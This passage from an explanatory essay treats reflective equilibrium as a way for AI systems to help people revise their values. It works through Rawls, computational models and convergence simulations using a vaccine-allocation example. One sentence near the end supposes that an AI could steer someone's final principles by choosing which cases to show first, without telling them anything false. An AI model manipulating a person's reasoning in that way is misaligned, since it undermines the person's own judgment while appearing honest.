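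Averaging can also produce values that the person will never hold. If someone is equally likely to end up giving a value a weight of 0 or 10, Armstrong's method gives it a weight of 5. The AI would then pursue a compromise that the person will reject in either case. Projection can similarly give Amira a credence that she doesn't have in any situation.

An advantage of the method over projection is that it uses the person's own values to help decide which judgments to revise. But its result depends on many choices, so a developer should check whether reasonable alternatives to those choices lead to the same action before relying on it.

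### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers usually deal with contradictory judgments by looking for principles that explain them. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium, which is reached when someone's principles agree with their judgments about particular cases. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person can revise either, then check how the change affects their other principles and judgments.

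According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. In narrow reflective equilibrium, people find principles that fit these judgments, changing the judgments only slightly. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other subjects, and they may change their minds completely.

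Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. They rate each combination of principles and judgments in three ways:

- Account measures how closely the judgments match what the principles imply.
- Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more.
- Faithfulness measures how many of the original judgments the person keeps.

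The total rating is a weighted sum, and in the examples the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The program finds the best principles for the current judgments, then the best judgments for those principles, and repeats until nothing changes.

Their examples use seven abstract sentences, which we can turn into judgments about where to send scarce vaccine. Two of the sentences are principles, "save the most lives" and "help the poorest first". The other five are judgments about cases:

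| Judgment | Follows from "save the most lives"? | Follows from "help the poorest first"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Of two equally poor towns, supply the one where more lives are at stake | Yes | No view |
| 2. Supply a rich city before a poor village, because it will save many more lives | Yes | No, the opposite |
| 3. Supply a poor city before a rich village, where it will save fewer lives | Yes | Yes |
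| 4. Supply a poor island before a rich port, though it will save slightly fewer lives | No, the opposite | Yes |
| 5. Of two towns where it will save equally many lives, supply the poorer | No view | Yes |

Suppose Amira accepts "help the poorest first" and judgments 1, 2 and 3. The principle contradicts judgment 2, so she has to give up one of them. Giving up either one is a single change, but in the model she gives up the principle, because "save the most lives" explains all three judgments.

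Now suppose she accepts all five judgments and neither principle. The judgments don't contradict one another, so projection wouldn't change them. The model does, because it also rewards simple principles. In one run, it first adopts "help the poorest first" and keeps judgment 1 as an extra principle. It then drops judgment 1, because one principle is simpler than two. By then it has already reversed judgment 2. Amira ends up sending the vaccine to the village even though it would save many more lives in the city.

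She might reasonably refuse, since a principle that gave weight to both lives and poverty could explain all five of her judgments. But the model is limited to the sentences listed at the start. Wide reflective equilibrium is meant to include a search for better principles, so a system that helps people reflect should be able to suggest new ones.

Faithfulness also gets only a tenth of the total weight here, so the model readily drops judgments that don't fit. Beisbart and colleagues discuss whether the right weights might depend on the subject or the person, but leave the question open. Even a large weight on faithfulness wouldn't guarantee good values. Critics point out that someone who starts with the considered judgment that random killing is a duty could reach an equilibrium that includes it.

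### Different starting points, different equilibria

When Amira starts with all five judgments, the model can also end with "save the most lives", which gets the same rating as "help the poorest first". The program chooses between them at random, so two runs from the same judgments can give the ministry opposite advice about the city and the village.

People can also move further apart by reflecting. Suppose Amira starts with judgments 1, 2 and 3, and Benito starts with 3, 4 and 5. None of Amira's judgments contradicts any of Benito's. The model leads Amira to "save the most lives" and, because the example is symmetrical, it leads Benito to "help the poorest first". They now disagree about the principles, the city and the island.

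Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten people who considered one case at a time. Each case was a list of features, such as YYYN, where Y means the case has a feature and N means it doesn't. A principle consisted of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases could differ from it. When a principle conflicted with an intuition, a simulated person could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change either the typical case or the limit.

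Suppose two people treat YYYN as the typical case and accept any case that differs from it in at most one feature. They then meet NYYY, which seems right to them but differs in two. One changes the typical case to YYYY and the other changes it to NYYN. Both now accept NYYY, but they disagree about other cases, such as YNYY, which only the first accepts. Later changes can add to the disagreement.

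When the ten people in a group started with different principles, they usually reached close to ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle, considering the cases in the same order, and agreeing on which features mattered most all made agreement more likely, but even then some groups didn't agree. Having more intuitions generally made agreement less likely, because each conflict gave people another chance to choose differently.

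The simulated people never talked to one another and could not reopen a case once they had decided it. Real people can do both, so they may agree more often. They also have weaknesses that the simulation leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and expertise did not reduce the effect. An AI that chose which cases to show someone first could therefore influence their final principles without telling them anything false.

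Philosophers disagree about whether these differences count against moral realism. Michael Smith holds that moral realism can be true only if rational people would converge on the same moral view. Other realists reply that reflective equilibrium can provide evidence about moral facts without always leading to them. Rawls avoided the question by treating the method as a kind of psychology, which doesn't require objective moral truths.

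T. M. Scanlon, another defender of the method, suggests tracing two equilibria back to the point where they separated and asking which step was better. An AI could do this for Amira instead of choosing a principle at random. It could show her that one principle requires her to give up her judgment about the city and the other her judgment about the island. It could then ask which judgment she would rather keep, or whether she can think of a principle that lets her keep both.
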